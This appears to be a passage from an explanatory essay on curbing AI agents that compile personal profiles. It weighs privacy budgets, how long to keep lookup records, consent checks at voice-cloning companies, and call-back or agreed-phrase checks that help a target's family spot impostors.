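|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.3 | 96% |

Because losses add up, whoever runs a database can set a limit on the total loss, called a privacy budget. With a budget of 2.2, the union would have to stop after two answers or make each answer less reliable.

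Developers can borrow the principle that a harmless answer may use up part of a limited allowance, but the method itself doesn't transfer. It hides individuals within statistics about a group, whereas a question about Dana is about one person. An agent that added random noise to her birth date would be giving a false one. There is also no obvious way to decide how much of the allowance each fact should use, because her finishing time reveals almost nothing until somebody matches it to a forum post.

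A budget also works only if people have to go through the database to get the data. Dwork holds a database responsible for what it adds to the information available elsewhere, and excludes what people post about themselves on the web. But an AI agent gathers its facts from the web. If a developer's agent stopped answering questions about Dana, other agents could still read her staff page and race results online, so no developer's budget can cap her total exposure. A budget could still limit what the developer's own agent adds, such as a date of birth worked out from her posts.

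### A record of who looked up whom

To count requests across sessions, a developer must record which users asked about which people. That record would show that a tenant had read about her landlord's lawsuits, that a woman had checked a new boyfriend for convictions, or that a reporter was interested in an official months before publishing anything. Some of these users would be in danger if the person they had looked up saw the record.

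The record could also expose Dana. To count questions about her and about her forum nickname as one file, a developer would have to store the fact that the nickname is hers, which the rule is partly meant to keep strangers from learning.

Dwork warns that organisations may find new uses for stored data and that courts can demand it. A company in financial trouble may also sell it. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to a chatbot company's plan to auction the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts on 1 December. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors. A log that a developer kept for safety could be sold in the same way.

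Removing users' names from the log would not make it safe. Dwork recalls that AOL once released search histories with a random code in place of each user's name, and a *New York Times* reporter still traced one history to a woman in Georgia. Scrambling the search terms as well offers weak protection, because their statistical patterns can reveal them.

The choice for a developer is therefore how much to remember.

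| Design | What the developer keeps | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing after the conversation ends | A kit requested in one conversation | Anything spread over several |
| Daily limit per account | One number for each account | Mass profiling from one account | A single file compiled over several conversations |
| Seven-day record | The names each account looked up that week | A file that one account compiles within the week | Slower requests, and other accounts |
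| Long record across accounts | A lasting history of everyone's lookups | Slower requests, and any accounts the developer can link | Accounts it can't link, and other companies |

The daily limit offers the most protection for the least stored information. To enforce a cap of 20 profiles a day, a developer needs only a counter that resets at midnight, not a record of whom the profiles were about. A seven-day record holds about 2% of a year's lookups, so a thief or a court would get far less from it than from a permanent one. But a former partner may be willing to wait for the record to expire before looking up more about Dana, and details found earlier, such as a birth date, will still be correct.

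If the rule counted all users' requests about Dana together and 30 parents looked her up before an open evening, the later ones might get no answer. A landlord could also use up the allowance for his own name to keep tenants from reading about his lawsuits.

For most requests, a daily limit and a check within each conversation seem better than keeping records for a long time. A developer could keep names for a few days when a request shows signs of serious harm, such as interest in someone's home address and daily routine. Sun and colleagues conclude that stronger protection would need an additional measure, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for opening new accounts. Both would also burden the tenant, who might have to show a passport to read public court records. If companies pooled their records, they could count requests across providers, but they would create a central register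 of who is researching whom.

### Consent checks on voice clones

A company that clones voices can ask for consent when someone uploads a recording, without knowing what that person has searched for. But in March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it examined failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported that those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only required the user to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got past that. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which was the only somewhat effective check.

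There is little sign of improvement since then. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how they confirm consent and how many abusive users they catch before and after a voice is cloned. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), ElevenLabs replied that it blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures and uses both software and people to look for violations. The other three did not immediately respond. A block on famous voices would not protect Dana, because her voice would not be on the list.

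In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, asked regulators to investigate Speechify, alleging that it still relied on little more than a tick-box.

A spoken consent statement seems worth requiring, because it takes an honest user less than a minute and creates no record of anyone's searches. It would protect Dana much better if every company required it, since an impostor can choose the least demanding company. It also can't stop people from running cloning software on their own computers.

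### Checks outside the agent

People-search sites could limit how many reports each customer buys, and those that charge have payment details that help them recognise repeat customers. But each site has records of only its own customers, and it earns money from their searches. Removing Dana's entry would do more, because no company's agent can read a page that no longer exists. Removal works only if the page's publisher agrees or has to comply.

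An impostor's target can also check who is contacting them, even without knowing how the impostor got the facts. CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Can Create a Fake Loved One From 3 Seconds* (2026) advises people to answer an urgent request for money by calling back on a saved number. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so it isn't a neutral source on fraud, but the advice makes sense. If Dana's sister hangs up and calls Dana, she doesn't have to judge whether the voice was real, which listeners in the experiments did badly.

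A call-back fails if Dana doesn't answer or if the impostor has taken over her number. A phrase that the sisters agreed on in person avoids both problems. Unlike a pet's name, it isn't on any web page, so an agent can't find it. The Ferrari executive improvised something similar when he asked about a book recommendation. The phrase only works, though, if it stays secret and a frightened sister asks for it. None of the voice-clone experiments tested whether people would remember to ask.

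Banks can build such checks into their procedures instead of relying on customers to stay alert. If a clerk calls the number on file before moving money, an impostor has much less reason to learn Dana's birth date.

These checks and the rule on compiling facts can support each other. In the earlier example, a profile cost $3 and an attempt at fraud brought in $20 on average. Checks by recipients alone would have to stop more than 85% of otherwise successful frauds to make the fraud unprofitable. If the rule also stopped 60% of attempts to compile a profile, each completed profile would cost $7.50. Stopping 65% of otherwise successful frauds would then be enough, because average takings would fall to $7. This assumes that the two safeguards work independently.

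Call-backs and consent checks won't stop Dana's former partner from finding out where she lives. But an agent can decline to look for her address even if it keeps no record of his earlier searches.
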